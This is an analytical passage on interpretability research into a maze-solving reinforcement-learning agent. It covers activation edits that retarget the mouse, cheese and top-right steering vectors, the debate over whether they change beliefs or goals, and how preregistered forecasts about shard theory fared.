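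The activation to change depends on where the mouse should go. The team stretched the channel's 16-by-16 grid linearly over the 25-by-25 maze, so the activation in the eighth column from the left, for example, is centred over the maze's twelfth column. Each activation covers two or three squares on average, so an edit targets a small neighbourhood. In a 13-by-13 maze, the accessible part spans only about eight activations in each direction.

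The edit often worked, and in several mazes the mouse ignored the real cheese and walked to the chosen spot. In seed 0 it worked reliably for targets in the top half of the maze and less well for those in the bottom half. The team also edited all eleven channels in three randomly generated mazes, without selecting for impressive results, and could not redirect the mouse in one of them. Mini and colleagues compare these failures to the unmodified mouse, which also ignores real cheese in some places.

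The +5.5 edit calls for caution because it is roughly nine times the value that real cheese produces in channel 55, which is about 0.6. The team tried a range of values, tuned them by hand on seed 0, and kept the higher one because it worked better. An activation that far out of range may affect the later layers in ways that never occur in ordinary play. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town on an agent in the game Heist, reports that most successful edits of this kind also needed values far above the normal range. The thesis treats these edits as probes of the network's structure rather than copies of its natural behaviour. Resampling is less vulnerable to this problem because each value it inserts comes from a real maze. The two experiments therefore support each other, since resampling uses realistic values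 and the +5.5 edit shows that changing a single activation can redirect the mouse.

In another edit, the team replaced the entire channel with −0.2 everywhere except for +5.6 at the target. The mouse went to the target about as readily as before. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had removed the positive patch there. The exact pattern of negative values thus seems to matter little. This fits the network's design, since the next residual block begins by setting all negative values to zero. However, the block's shortcut adds its input to its output, so negative values can still reach later layers, and the design alone does not rule out that they have an effect.

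### Measuring how well the edits work

Animations of a mouse walking to a red dot do not show how often the edit succeeds. For the paper, the researchers therefore introduced a score, the normalized path probability. If the shortest path from the start s₀ to a target s_t takes t steps and the mouse needs action aᵢ on square sᵢ, the score is

P_path(s_t | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

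The product is the probability that the mouse walks straight to the target without pausing or turning back. Taking the t-th root gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, a typical probability per step. For the starting square, the score is the probability of standing still.

If the target is four steps away and the network gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.324, so the mouse walks straight there about one time in three. The score is the fourth root of that product, about 0.75.

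Taking the root makes near and distant squares comparable, since otherwise every distant square would look hard to reach. If every step has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 for a path of any length, although the mouse completes a 10-step path without a mistake 35% of the time and a 40-step path only 1.5% of the time. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the mouse arrives in 70% of attempts. The score also doesn't count attempts in which the mouse hesitates or takes a wrong step but still arrives.

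But the root can hide a single decisive fork. Suppose that on a 20-step path the network gives the right move a probability of 0.95 at nineteen squares and 0.01 at the decision square. The mouse walks that path in about 0.4% of attempts, yet the score is 0.76. High scores are therefore less informative than low ones, because a low score occurs only if the network disfavours the right move at many squares or rules it out almost completely at one.

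### Where retargeting succeeds and where it fails

Mini and colleagues computed the score for the first 100 maze seeds. They removed the cheese, to reduce variation, and aimed an edit at each free square in turn. They compared the unmodified network with three versions of the edit, whose strengths they had tuned separately:

| Edit | Channels | Value of the changed activation in each channel |
|---|---|---|
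| One channel | 55 | +5.5 |
| Seven "effective" channels | 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 113 | +2.3 |
| All eleven channels | 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99, 113 | +1.0 |

In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged over all free squares was 0.647 when only channel 55 was edited and 0.695 when all eleven channels were. The authors call this a slight improvement, but the difference compounds over a long path. If every step had the average probability, the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away in 1.3% of attempts with the single-channel edit and 2.6% with the eleven-channel edit. Real paths are more uneven, with some squares easy to reach and others almost impossible.

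Across maze sizes, editing all eleven channels worked best, followed by editing the seven effective channels, then channel 55 alone. Strengthening the channel 55 edit did not make it as effective as the others. The total size of the change does not explain this order, because the seven edits add up to 16.1 and the eleven only to 11. Moderate edits to more channels seem to work better than strong edits to a few.

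All three edits became less effective as the mazes grew. The team's early impression from its three published examples was the opposite, because the largest maze had seemed the easiest to control.

The score depended most on how many steps the target was from the nearest square on the path to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the score was about 0.9 for targets on the path. It dropped below 0.3 at about 25 steps and stayed near 0.2 beyond that. Few mazes are large enough to contain such distant squares, so the averages there are less certain.

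The high score on the path is weak evidence of the edit's effect, because the unmodified mouse tends to walk that way anyway. Mini and his co-authors therefore also divided each score by the unmodified network's score. The ratio was highest, around 5, for targets fairly near the path. It declined with distance but stayed above 1, so the edit made targets at every distance more likely to be reached. For remote targets, though, the increase was far too small to get the mouse there. The edit could draw the mouse into side corridors, but it could not overcome the mouse's tendency to go up and right over a long distance.

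### What the eleven channels leave out

For comparison, the researchers placed real cheese on each square and computed the same score with the unmodified network. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. They infer that the network contains cheese-seeking mechanisms besides the eleven channels.

The comparison does not establish this, though it is plausible. Real cheese produces a patch of moderate activations whose shape and size differ from channel to channel, whereas the edit sets one activation in each channel, always to the same value. The edit might therefore do worse than real cheese even if the eleven channels were the network's only source of information about the cheese. A fairer test would be to copy the eleven channels' activations from a maze with real cheese at the target and compare the resulting score with that of real cheese. Any remaining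 gap would have to come from the other 117 channels.

As a control, the team replaced eleven randomly chosen channels from among the others, and the position of the donor's cheese made no appreciable difference (0.54% against 0.60%). If a lot of information about the cheese were spread evenly over the other channels, the position should have mattered. Any such information is probably small in amount, or sits in a few channels that the random choice mostly missed.

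Even an edit that imitated cheese perfectly would not bring the mouse to some squares, because the mouse often doesn't go to real cheese that is far from the corner.

### Redundant, distributed, and made of parts

Mini and colleagues describe the network's representation of the goal as redundant, distributed and retargetable. It is redundant because several channels track the cheese's position, and distributed because no single channel controls the mouse's pursuit of it. The results support both descriptions, since switching off channel 55 weakened the pursuit only slightly, editing one channel was enough to redirect the mouse, and editing ten more improved the result modestly. In one maze, resampling four channels (42, 55, 77 and 88) sent the mouse to a new place.

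The pattern may not extend to other agents. The Heist agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* has to collect several objects in order. It uses the same channels for all of them, at different levels of activation, instead of a dedicated channel for each.

Redundancy does not establish shard theory's stronger claim that a tendency consists of subshards that can be altered separately. Eleven copies of one signal would be redundant, but they would not be subshards in any interesting sense, because subshards would have to do different things.

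The team's evidence for such a difference comes mainly from three channels. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini also applied integrated gradients, which estimates how much each internal number contributes to the output by gradually changing it from a baseline to its actual value, and found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. The team interprets this to mean that each channel starts a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

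The mouse moved competently even when an edit put the cheese on the left in channel 55 while channel 88 still had it on the right. Turner added that this was not guaranteed. If the network had used the cheese's position to work out where the top-right corner was, the conflict could have seriously impaired the mouse's navigation. The result supports the idea that the later layers can combine separate signals, each of which attracts the mouse to a place.

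The case for subshards is much weaker than the case for cheese tracking. The team judged the difference between channels 42 and 55 by watching a few mazes, and published no measurements of where each channel has its effect. It had tuned the edit's strength for channel 55, so part of the difference could come from using a strength that doesn't suit channel 42. The team also left channel 42, along with three others, out of its seven effective channels. In its forum post, the team said it did not know how to use channel 42 reliably and did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels.

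Redundancy is a more ordinary explanation for why the channels respond differently to edits. Training doesn't penalize a network for storing the same fact several times, and the filters that pick up the cheese will differ somewhat in scale and sharpness, so later layers will give them different weights. This would happen even if the network had a single procedure for going to the cheese. To show that the channels belong to distinct parts of a tendency, an experimenter would have to predict in which mazes channel 42 matters and channel 88 does not, then switch each off and see whether the mouse's pursuit of the cheese weakens only in the predicted mazes.

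*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a later study of the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer stand for directions such as up or right, and that they often point to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The eleven channels mark a place, so before that layer's output the network has to turn the place into a direction and weigh it against its tendency to go to the corner. The edits show that changing the place can change the outcome, but not whether they alter a goal or only the network's information about where the cheese is. Tracing the steps between these channels and the mouse's moves would also help to answer that question.

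## Adding and subtracting steering vectors in the maze

Steering vectors are a second kind of edit that bears on whether the experimenters change the mouse's goal or only the network's information about the maze. To make one, the experimenters run the network on two nearly identical mazes and take the difference between the activations. They then add this difference to later computations or subtract it, instead of picking channels by eye and setting their values by hand. Turner's group built two steering vectors. Subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and adding the top-right vector draws it to the top-right corner.

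### The recipe for the cheese vector

Turner took the idea from work on a "truth vector" in language models, and it was the first edit the group tried. The group runs the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese and once without. Write Activ(m, c, s) for the layer's activations when the maze has layout m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at s, and let s₀ be the starting square. Mini and colleagues define

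cheese vector = Activ(m, c, s₀) − Activ(m, no cheese, s₀)

edited activations = Activ(m, c, s) + α × cheese vector

The coefficient α is −1 for subtracting the vector and +1 for adding it. The other values tried made no appreciable difference. The vector is computed once for each maze and applied at every step of the mouse's walk, and the network's weights stay unchanged.

The group's first forum post illustrates this with an imaginary network that has only two activations. They are (1, 3) when the maze contains cheese and (0, 2) when it doesn't, so the cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1). Later, when the mouse is in the top-right corner and the cheese is still in the maze, the activations are (0, 0). Subtracting the cheese vector changes them to (−1, −1), and the network finishes its computation from those values.

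At the starting square the subtraction is trivial because it turns (1, 3) back into (0, 2), which is exactly what the network computes when there is no cheese. The group argues that the edit is a real test everywhere else, because the activations there also reflect the mouse's new position, and the network would not necessarily compute (−1, −1) in the corner of a maze without cheese.

This is correct, but it makes the subtraction sound less trivial than it is. A pixel can influence at most a 10-by-10 block of each channel at this layer, so the cheese vector is zero outside a block around the cheese, and at most about 12,800 of its 32,768 entries are nonzero. The mouse likewise affects only a block around itself. If the two blocks don't overlap when the mouse is at its starting square or when it is at its current one, the cheese changes the activations by the same amounts in both positions,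 and the subtraction removes its effect exactly. The blocks are certain to be separate only when the mouse and the cheese are at least about 16 squares apart, horizontally or vertically. At shorter distances the subtraction can leave an error, which is probably small until the mouse and the cheese are close, since a pixel's influence usually fades towards the edge of its block.

### What subtracting it does

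Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision square in the first 100 mazes. The median probability of the move towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while the probability of the move towards the top-right corner rose substantially. Other actions, such as standing still or turning back towards the start, changed little. The move towards the cheese became noticeably more likely in only one maze, seed 16, where its probability rose by 0.005.

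The measurement covers only the most important move in each maze. A useful benchmark would be the same probability in the same mazes with the cheese deleted from the picture. If that median were also about 0.03, the edit would work as well as deletion. The group compared the edit with deletion only by looking at the arrows in individual mazes.

A large enough disturbance of any kind might make the mouse miss the cheese by ruining its navigation. To check this, the group added random numbers about the same size as the cheese vector's entries. The arrows became short and scattered, and the mouse's behaviour was partly incoherent. When the group subtracted the cheese vector instead, the mouse still walked competently towards the top right.

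Random noise is a weak control because it doesn't resemble anything the network normally computes. The group ran a better one by applying the cheese vector from seed 0 in seed 3, where the cheese is elsewhere, and it had no effect. That vector was also a difference between two real runs of the network, so a cheese vector's effect in its own maze must depend on matching the position of the cheese, and can't be explained by the size or realistic structure of the edit.

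### Hiding the cheese at one place

The group first hypothesized that the vector represented a general motivation for cheese, so the mouse would seek cheese less if they subtracted the vector and more if they added it. But adding it had almost no effect. The failure in seed 3 also counts against the hypothesis, since a general motivation should carry over to a maze with cheese in a different spot.

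Peli Grietzer proposed that the edit works on perception instead. On his account, subtracting the vector makes the later layers respond as if there were no cheese at one place in the image. Adding it signals cheese where the network already detects it, so it changes little. The eleven-channel edit gives this some support, because it worked best at a strength not far above what real cheese produces in channel 55. A much stronger signal may have little extra effect when all the channels agree.

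Grietzer's hypothesis predicts that a cheese vector will work in a different maze if the cheese is in the same place. Seed 795 differs from seed 0 in layout and wall colour, but its cheese is at the same position in the image. Seed 0's vector made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795. Vectors often transferred between mazes whose cheese positions differed by up to two squares in each direction, which fits the coarseness of the layer's grid.

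It also predicts that subtracting the vector will have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The two sets of arrows were nearly identical in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete approximation of the vector's effect.

Seed 7 is a maze of only 5 by 5 squares, so the mouse is never far from the cheese and their blocks of activations always overlap. The subtraction should be least exact here. The mismatch may therefore be an error in hiding the cheese, which would not require the vector to have a second function. Comparing mazes of different sizes could test this.

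One commenter on the first post was "pretty sure" that subtracting the vector simply stops the agent from seeing the cheese. He pointed out that subtracting it from the pixels would remove the cheese from the image, so he expected the subtraction to work at pretty much any layer where the network is still mostly decoding the image. He thought the first layer where it failed would be where the network had started to plan its moves. According to Turner, the group subtracted the vector at every available layer and kept the one that seemed interesting. Turner later recalled that the other layers had not given good results, though he had not rechecked. If Turner is right, the results at the earliest layers are puzzling, because subtracting the vector there should come closest to erasing the cheese from the image. A published measurement for each layer would show whether the commenter was right.

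Turner also tried the technique on the sister networks trained with cheese in regions of other sizes. The network with n = 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to remove. The result for n = 2 was ambiguous because that mouse rarely moves towards cheese. Turner judged from arrows in example mazes that subtracting the vector worked in basically the same way in all the others, although with n = 14 the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese. The effect therefore also occurs in networks other than the one the group had picked for being interesting.

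The network with n = 6 is an exception, because adding its cheese vector increased cheese-seeking in seed 0. This is evidence against the claim that adding the vector is redundant when the network already sees the cheese, unless this network represents cheese less strongly to begin with. The result comes from one maze, and many more would have to be tested to know how often addition works.

### The top-right vector

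If the team had found only the cheese vector, it could have been luck. Turner hoped that the method would extend to language models, and a sceptical member of the team replied that more than one vector should then work in the maze. Turner agreed, but he had already looked for others in January 2023 and failed, so the top-right vector came after several misses.

It rests on an observation of Grietzer's: the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the highest square it can reach there is nearer the extreme corner. Turner took a maze, opened a corridor to the extreme top-right corner, and ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged:

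top-right vector = Activ(maze with the corridor) − Activ(original maze)

He applied it at the same layer as the cheese vector. The corner has to be connected to the rest of the maze, since an isolated empty square there does not produce the effect.

The definition in the paper's main text reverses the two terms and removes the cheese from the maze with the corridor. Both are probably mistakes, since the paper's appendix and Turner's post use the order given here, and Turner writes in the post that the cheese stays the same. If the cheese were missing from one maze, the difference would also contain a cheese vector, and the mouse might head for the corner only because the edit had hidden the cheese.

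In seed 0, where the unmodified mouse often stops well short of the corner, adding the vector sends it all the way up. Turner shows similar changes in seeds 2 and 22 but none in seed 1, a 3-by-3 maze. Smaller mazes were usually less affected, and he did not know why.

He also varied the coefficient in seed 0. At 0.5 the effect was minor, and at 1 the attraction was strong. At 5 and 10 the main visible change was that the mouse went up rather than down in the rightmost column. At 20 the behaviour broke down, and moves down or left became much more likely across the maze. Turner describes the attraction as highly adjustable. The examples show that it can be made weak or strong, but not that it can be adjusted smoothly, since the effect hardly grew between 1 and 10.

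Mini and colleagues report that adding the vector raised the probability of moving towards the corner at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Subtracting it did not lower that probability, which surprised them. Turner could not explain this, or why adding the cheese vector did nothing.

A commenter on Turner's post offered an explanation that resembles Grietzer's. The vector is the difference that an open path makes, so adding it creates the illusion of a path to the corner. Subtracting it removes the trace of a path that isn't there, which does nothing. On this view the four results for the main network follow one rule:

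| Edit | Effect on the mouse | What the edit does to the picture, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Mostly ignores the cheese | Removes cheese that is there |
| Add the cheese vector | Almost none | Adds cheese where there already is some |
| Add the top-right vector | Drawn to the corner | Adds a path that is missing |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Almost none | Removes a path that is already missing |

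Another commenter doubted this. He argued that if the network has already turned the information about the path into a general pull towards the top right by this layer, subtracting the vector should weaken the pull in every maze. It doesn't, which suggests that the layer holds something closer to information about the path than to the pull itself. He predicted that the asymmetry might weaken or disappear at a later layer.

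The transfer experiments fit the perceptual reading fairly well. The vector from seed 0 sent the mouse to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28 it did not quite do so, and its effect looked more like a tendency to go up and then right. The vector from the tiny maze of seed 1, applied to the much larger maze of seed 60, drew the mouse to the middle, where it navigated competently. Turner calls this "strange pathing". A natural explanation is that the padding puts the top-right corner of a 3-by-3 maze near the centre of the image. A vector that marked a place in the image would therefore attract the mouse to the centre, whereas one that encoded a general desire for the top right would still send it to the corner.

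### Both vectors at once

Turner then subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if each edit had its usual effect. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two did not interfere destructively. They showed this with arrows in an example maze, and in their appendix heading they say only that the vectors "sometimes do not" interfere.

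Turner was puzzled that the edits did not break the network's internal computations, that their effects roughly added up, and that a motivation to go to the corner was not entangled with information about the walls. The layer's local structure partly explains these results. Each vector is nonzero only near the place where its two source mazes differ, so when the cheese is far from the corner, the two edits change mostly separate sets of activations. Each set ends up with values close to those the network would compute on a real maze, one without cheese or one with an open corridor. This does not explain why the mouse tolerates a coefficient of 10, which produces activations far from those on any real maze, or show that the later layers keep the two effects separate.

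An appealing interpretation under shard theory is that the network has a cheese shard and a corner shard, and that the experimenter can turn one down and the other up. The results add to the evidence for two tendencies. With the cheese hidden, the mouse still navigates competently towards the top right, and the edit that attracts it to the corner leaves its ability to solve the maze intact. The pull towards the corner can therefore operate without the cheese signal, and halfway through the network the two signals are separate enough for an experimenter to change one without changing the other.

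The group can switch off cheese-seeking and strengthen the pull towards the corner. The case would be much stronger if it could also remove that pull and leave cheese-seeking alone. Subtracting the top-right vector should have done this but didn't, and the group has no other vector that does.

The results are also consistent with a single fixed scale of values. A commenter illustrated this with an admittedly oversimplified utility function of x + y, plus 10 if the mouse finds the cheese, where x and y are the mouse's coordinates. Suppose the cheese is at (20, 12) and the best other square the mouse can reach is worth 40. The cheese is worth 42, so the mouse goes there. If an edit makes the corner at (24, 24) seem open, the mouse goes to the corner instead, because it is worth 48. If an edit hides the cheese, the mouse goes to the square worth 40. This agent would respond to both vectors much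 as the real mouse does, without any change in its values. The two vectors show that the network uses information about the cheese and about the corner. To tell two shards from one scale with two terms, an experimenter would need an edit that changes how the network weighs the cheese and the corner.

### A belief or a motive

The same question arose in the comments on the group's first post, which had described channel 55 as part of the agent's cheese-seeking motivation. One commenter asked why the channel was not simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. He argued that moving the cheese should most straightforwardly change the agent's model of the cheese's location, so a channel that follows the cheese is more likely to be part of that model.

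Grietzer replied that the channels differ from one another, which led him to see each one as a "perceptual gate" to a slightly different way of pursuing cheese. If he is right, the channels do more than store the same fact several times, but there is little evidence for these differences.

Turner replied that he used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target in the maze, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Changing the agent's representation of where the cheese is is therefore one way to change the motivation. He added that any motivation must ultimately be made of simple operations that are not themselves motivational, and that people will find it strange the first few times they see one taken apart. They may wonder where the motive is in a channel that only encodes the cheese's location.

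Turner's general point is sound, because no single number in a network will look like a desire. But his definition is broad enough to settle the question in advance. The first-layer filters that pick out yellow specks are also part of the computation that attracts the mouse to the cheese, so disabling them would count as changing its motivation, although most people would call that blinding it. Turner uses "want" in a similarly broad sense in the post on the top-right vector, where the network "wants" the corner if something in it steers the mouse there in some contexts. He thought this description was reasonable given the available data but could imagine changing his mind.

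The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to primitive parts and that editing a belief about the cheese's location redirects the mouse, but he objected that this would not give scalable control. The mouse simply goes where it believes the cheese is, so the experimenter can easily choose the belief that produces the desired walk. In an agent that makes complicated plans, there is no reliable mapping from a state of its world model to a kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket or petting all the cats. To get such behaviour, one would have to find and edit the parts that he would call the agent's values. He thought it plausible that such parts exist. His classic example was a utility function, though he allowed that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one. He also allowed that the objection might not apply if the group wanted something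 other than control.

Turner agreed that edits to beliefs would not give scalable control, and he did not think it very practical to control an artificial general intelligence by redirecting its internal search. He was mainly interested in the structure of learned motivations, which might show how to design training that produces the intended goals, and in new techniques for interpreting and steering AI systems. He did not withdraw the word "motivation" for channel 55, and the commenter did not dispute that the channel helps cause cheese-seeking.

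Their remaining disagreement was mostly about terminology, but editing the mouse's information and editing its goal should also have different empirical effects. If subtracting the cheese vector reduced the mouse's interest in cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding the vector should increase that interest. But subtracting it works only when the cheese is within about two squares of one place, and adding it does almost nothing in the main network. Both facts favour the view that the vector changes what the mouse perceives. They also make its effect resemble that of the small edits researchers had earlier used to blind an agent to particular objects in the game CoinRun.

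## Forecasts made before the results, and how they came out

Most of the maze results can be described in terms of shards once they are known. When the mouse stopped halfway up the right-hand side, the team could suppose a third shard, and when a regression weight had the wrong sign, they could suspect a statistical artefact. Shard theory is stated so loosely that it can fit almost any result this way. A forecast written down beforehand is a better test, provided that people who don't hold the theory would have forecast something different.

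Turner and his trainees each recorded predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. Less than two weeks before the main findings came out in March 2023, Turner invited outsiders to forecast them too, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He described the network's training, asked readers to answer before looking at anyone else's answers, and committed to sharing the results whether or not they were impressive.

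### The questionnaire

The first questions are open ones about behaviour: what the mouse will do when the cheese is outside the training region, which features of the maze will matter, and how the network might work. Most of the others ask for a credence, a probability that a statement will turn out true. They cover four subjects:

- how far an edit can reduce cheese-seeking, and whether an edit can send the mouse to chosen places
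- whether the network has one goal, several, or something else
- how often the network's most probable move is the one that its critic, the output that estimates future reward, rates highest
- in an appendix, how each of ten distances affects the mouse's choice

The team wrote the questions after finishing its first phase of experiments, so the questions could reveal the answers. Turner later said that he had included some questions to hide what exactly the team had found. But one question's example of an interpretable influence is almost a description of channel 55: a positive activation that marks where the agent is trying to go and redirects the agent when changed. Credences on this question were mostly between 50% and 90%, and the results support the prediction, but the hint makes these successes less impressive.

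### One goal, several, or something weirder

At least seven people posted forecasts, and five of them gave probabilities for the central question. This was whether the network had a single objective that it planned towards "in some reasonable sense", several contextually activated goals, or something weirder than either.

| Respondent | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
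|---|---|---|---|
| Had talked to the team about its results | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected several algorithms at once | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| Expected filters that push and pull the mouse | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Filled in an earlier version of the questions | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Had studied the agent in the game Heist | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Four of the five respondents thought a single objective was unlikely. The fifth was also the only one to give "something weirder" less than 30%. This respondent's answer is undated and may have been written after the results.

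The published results don't show which of the five did best. They count against a mouse that simply wants the corner or simply wants the cheese, but "in some reasonable sense" could include one complicated objective. The questionnaire also didn't explain how to tell several goals from something weirder. The respondent who had talked to the team chose the weird option partly out of a general suspicion that networks are messy and that people seldom find clean structure in them. The team later said the mouse's goals are "richer" than cheese and corner, which could support either several goals or something weirder.

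A related question was whether "we will conclude" that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one that roughly pursues cheese and one that pursues the corner. Five people gave credences from 60% to 85%, and the team did conclude something close to this. The question is easier to score, but only because it concerns the team's own conclusion. The respondent who expected several algorithms declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want".

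### Distance to the cheese

The written forecasts of the mouse's behaviour were often good. One respondent expected it to go to the top right unless it came within about five squares of the cheese. Another expected it to take the shortest path to the cheese in very small mazes, and in very large ones to go to the corner before looking for cheese. The respondent who expected several algorithms thought cheese below or to the left of the mouse would attract it less, because it seldom had to move in those directions during training. The respondent who imagined filters that push and pull wrote that the mouse would be less likely to reach the cheese the farther the cheese was from the training region. In the later regressions, an effect of almost exactly this kind was the strongest.

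Most respondents assumed the mouse would go to the corner by default. In mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it reached the cheese 69% to 71% of the time, depending on the sample. Respondents may have underestimated this, but few of them said how often they expected the mouse to reach the cheese.

Only one person posted numbers for the appendix on distances. Each item is a claim that the mouse takes the cheese more often when a particular distance is shorter and the other factors are held constant.

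| Distance | Credence that shorter means more cheese | Result of the regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest effect |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 73% | Yes |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Yes in the main sample, but in doubt |
| Decision square to top-right region, straight line | 40% | No, the weight had the opposite sign |
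| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 92% | No, the weight had the opposite sign |

The 40% is notable because it leans the right way where the team's own expectation did not.

The question behind the 92% forecast, which looks like a bad miss, is faulty. The number of steps from the cheese to the corner is the sum of two other distances on the list, so holding those two constant also fixes it and leaves no effect to measure. The regressions avoided this problem by leaving out one of the three distances.

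Before the project began, Turner had singled out the effect of straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and Mini and colleagues credited its prediction to shard theory. The respondent who had talked to the team also forecast that straight-line distance would matter, but wrongly added that distance along the path would not. This respondent reasoned from the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere and so make "go to nearby cheese" an easy rule to learn. Shard theory was therefore not the only basis for the forecast, and the effect remains unproven.

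### Forecasts about editing the network

One question set a clear numerical standard. Could the team edit activations so that the mouse got the cheese much less often, while still reaching the corner at least three-quarters as often as before? Three respondents gave credences for reductions of different sizes:

| Reduction in how often the mouse gets the cheese | Credences |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 85% to 92% |
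| At least 70% | 80% to 85% |
| At least 90% | 50% to 70% |
| At least 99% | 25% to 60% |

Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of the move towards the cheese by about 96% and made moves towards the corner more likely. This very probably meets the 50% and 70% thresholds and probably the 90% threshold, but it doesn't show a 99% reduction. The comparison is approximate because the measurement covers one move at the decision square, while the forecast question concerns whole runs.

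A footnote to the question excludes "trivial" edits, such as replacing the layer's activations with those from the same maze with cheese in the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector comes close to such an edit, since at the starting square it gives exactly the activations of the same maze without cheese. Someone strict about the footnote could refuse to count the result. But the respondent who had talked to the team questioned the exclusion, and thought the interesting challenge was to find the smallest set of activations that needed replacing.

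The question about retargeting divided people more. It asks whether, in at least 75% of randomly generated mazes, the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations by editing no more than a given share of the activations. Six people gave numbers. If the share refers to the layer that the team edited, with its 32,768 activations, the limits work out as follows:

| Share of activations | Number in the layer | Lowest credence | Highest credence |
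|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3 | 1% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 10% | 62% |
| 1% | 327 | 22% | 80% |
| 10% | 3,276 | 25% | 90% |

The edits changed either a single activation in channel 55 (0.003% of the layer) or eleven activations in the cheese-tracking channels (0.03%), so they fall within the two strictest limits. But the team never showed that such edits work for a range of destinations in 75% of mazes. The edits failed in one of the three random mazes in the first post, and in later measurements their effect weakened with distance and in larger mazes, so the respondent who gave 75% to "not possible" may still be right.

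Another forecaster was 75% confident that, in very large mazes, no edit to less than a tenth of the activations would bring the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right at least a third of the time. When they asked for the figures after publication, Turner estimated, without running the statistics, that editing about 11 activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left and 14% for the bottom-right. If he was right, the forecast was too pessimistic about the top-left and correct about the bottom-right.

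Forecasts about the network's structure were more accurate. One respondent gave an 80% chance that the network had at least five easily interpretable channels, and the team found eleven that visibly track the cheese. Respondents were less confident that the team could change the mouse's destination without harming its general ability to solve mazes, giving probabilities from 12% to 80%. The edited mouse did generally keep that ability, but the respondent who answered 12% had required that the edit do more than change where the network perceives the cheese. The cheese vector seems mostly to hide the cheese at one place, so the result may not count against that forecast. The same respondent also anticipated the dispute over whether the team had edited a belief or a motive.

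### Questions still without an answer

Several questions have no published answer:

- Can a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the layer's activations, recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy? Credences ran from 60% to 80%.
- Can further training turn the network into a pure cheese-seeker for less than a tenth of the original computing cost? Here credences ran from 0.001% to 85%.
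- Is further training a more promising way than editing to change how often the mouse goes to the cheese? Three people answered, with 60%, 70% and 95%.
- How often does the network's most probable move agree with its critic? One respondent gave 85% to agreement at three-quarters or more of the decision squares in test mazes, and another gave 20%.

The last question matters most for the theory. If the mouse nearly always moved to the square with the highest estimated value, that estimate would be a natural candidate for the single scale that agents lack according to shard theory. Frequent mismatches between its moves and the estimates would rule out this version of the single-scale view, but not every version. Langosco and colleagues had already seen such mismatches in their own agents. In their first post, Mini and colleagues listed work on how well the two match, and on linear probes, among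 the results they were excited to release.

TurnTrout also promised a retrospective with the team's own answers, and the first results post repeated the promise. The retrospective does not seem to have appeared. As of December 2025, it was not on the forum's list of pages linking to the questionnaire.

This is a loss, because Turner wrote that a careful account of how much the project owed to shard theory would depend on his preregistered predictions and reasoning. Only fragments of these are public, including some credences about steering language models. The team also missed the chance to forecast the result of its most striking edit, because Turner tried moving the positive numbers in channel 55 before recording a prediction.

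### Shard theory or ordinary expertise

Turner has said that, before seeing how the mouse behaved outside training, he registered a forecast that it would tend to go to the top-right region and search for cheese more strongly there. He contrasts this with the hypothesis that training picks an arbitrary reward function that fits the training mazes. Such a function could reward anything in unfamiliar mazes, even reaching the bottom-left square, so what the mouse did would have almost no probability under that hypothesis.

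Turner also argued that the results falsify very confident versions of the view that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximize reward. Another commenter asked whether anyone held the version he described, in which a network's other biases only break ties between reward-maximizing policies. Few seem to have held it, since no questionnaire respondent predicted that the mouse would go to the cheese in every maze.

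A stronger rival is the ordinary expectation that a neural network will learn a mixture of rules of thumb. Roger, a commenter on a post about how people form values, doubted that replacing a learned value function with "a bunch of shards" would lead to different predictions from calling that function a neural network. The answers about the maze support him, since several respondents predicted the mixed behaviour from the network's filters, the varying size of the mazes or the moves that training required. But the respondents were not a neutral panel, because they had chosen to answer a post with "shard theory" in its title, and one of them compared an expected influence on the mouse to a shard. Some of their ordinary expertise may have come from reading Turner and Pope.

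The size of the effect on one's beliefs depends on a ratio:

odds on the theory after the result = odds before × P(result | theory) / P(result | rival)

Suppose shard theory assigns a 90% probability to the conclusion that the network combines a cheese policy with a corner policy, and the ordinary view assigns 65%, a typical answer to the questionnaire. The result then multiplies the odds in favor of shard theory by about 1.4, which raises a 50% chance that it is right to about 58%. A correct forecast can't add much more support than that if most informed people would also have made it.

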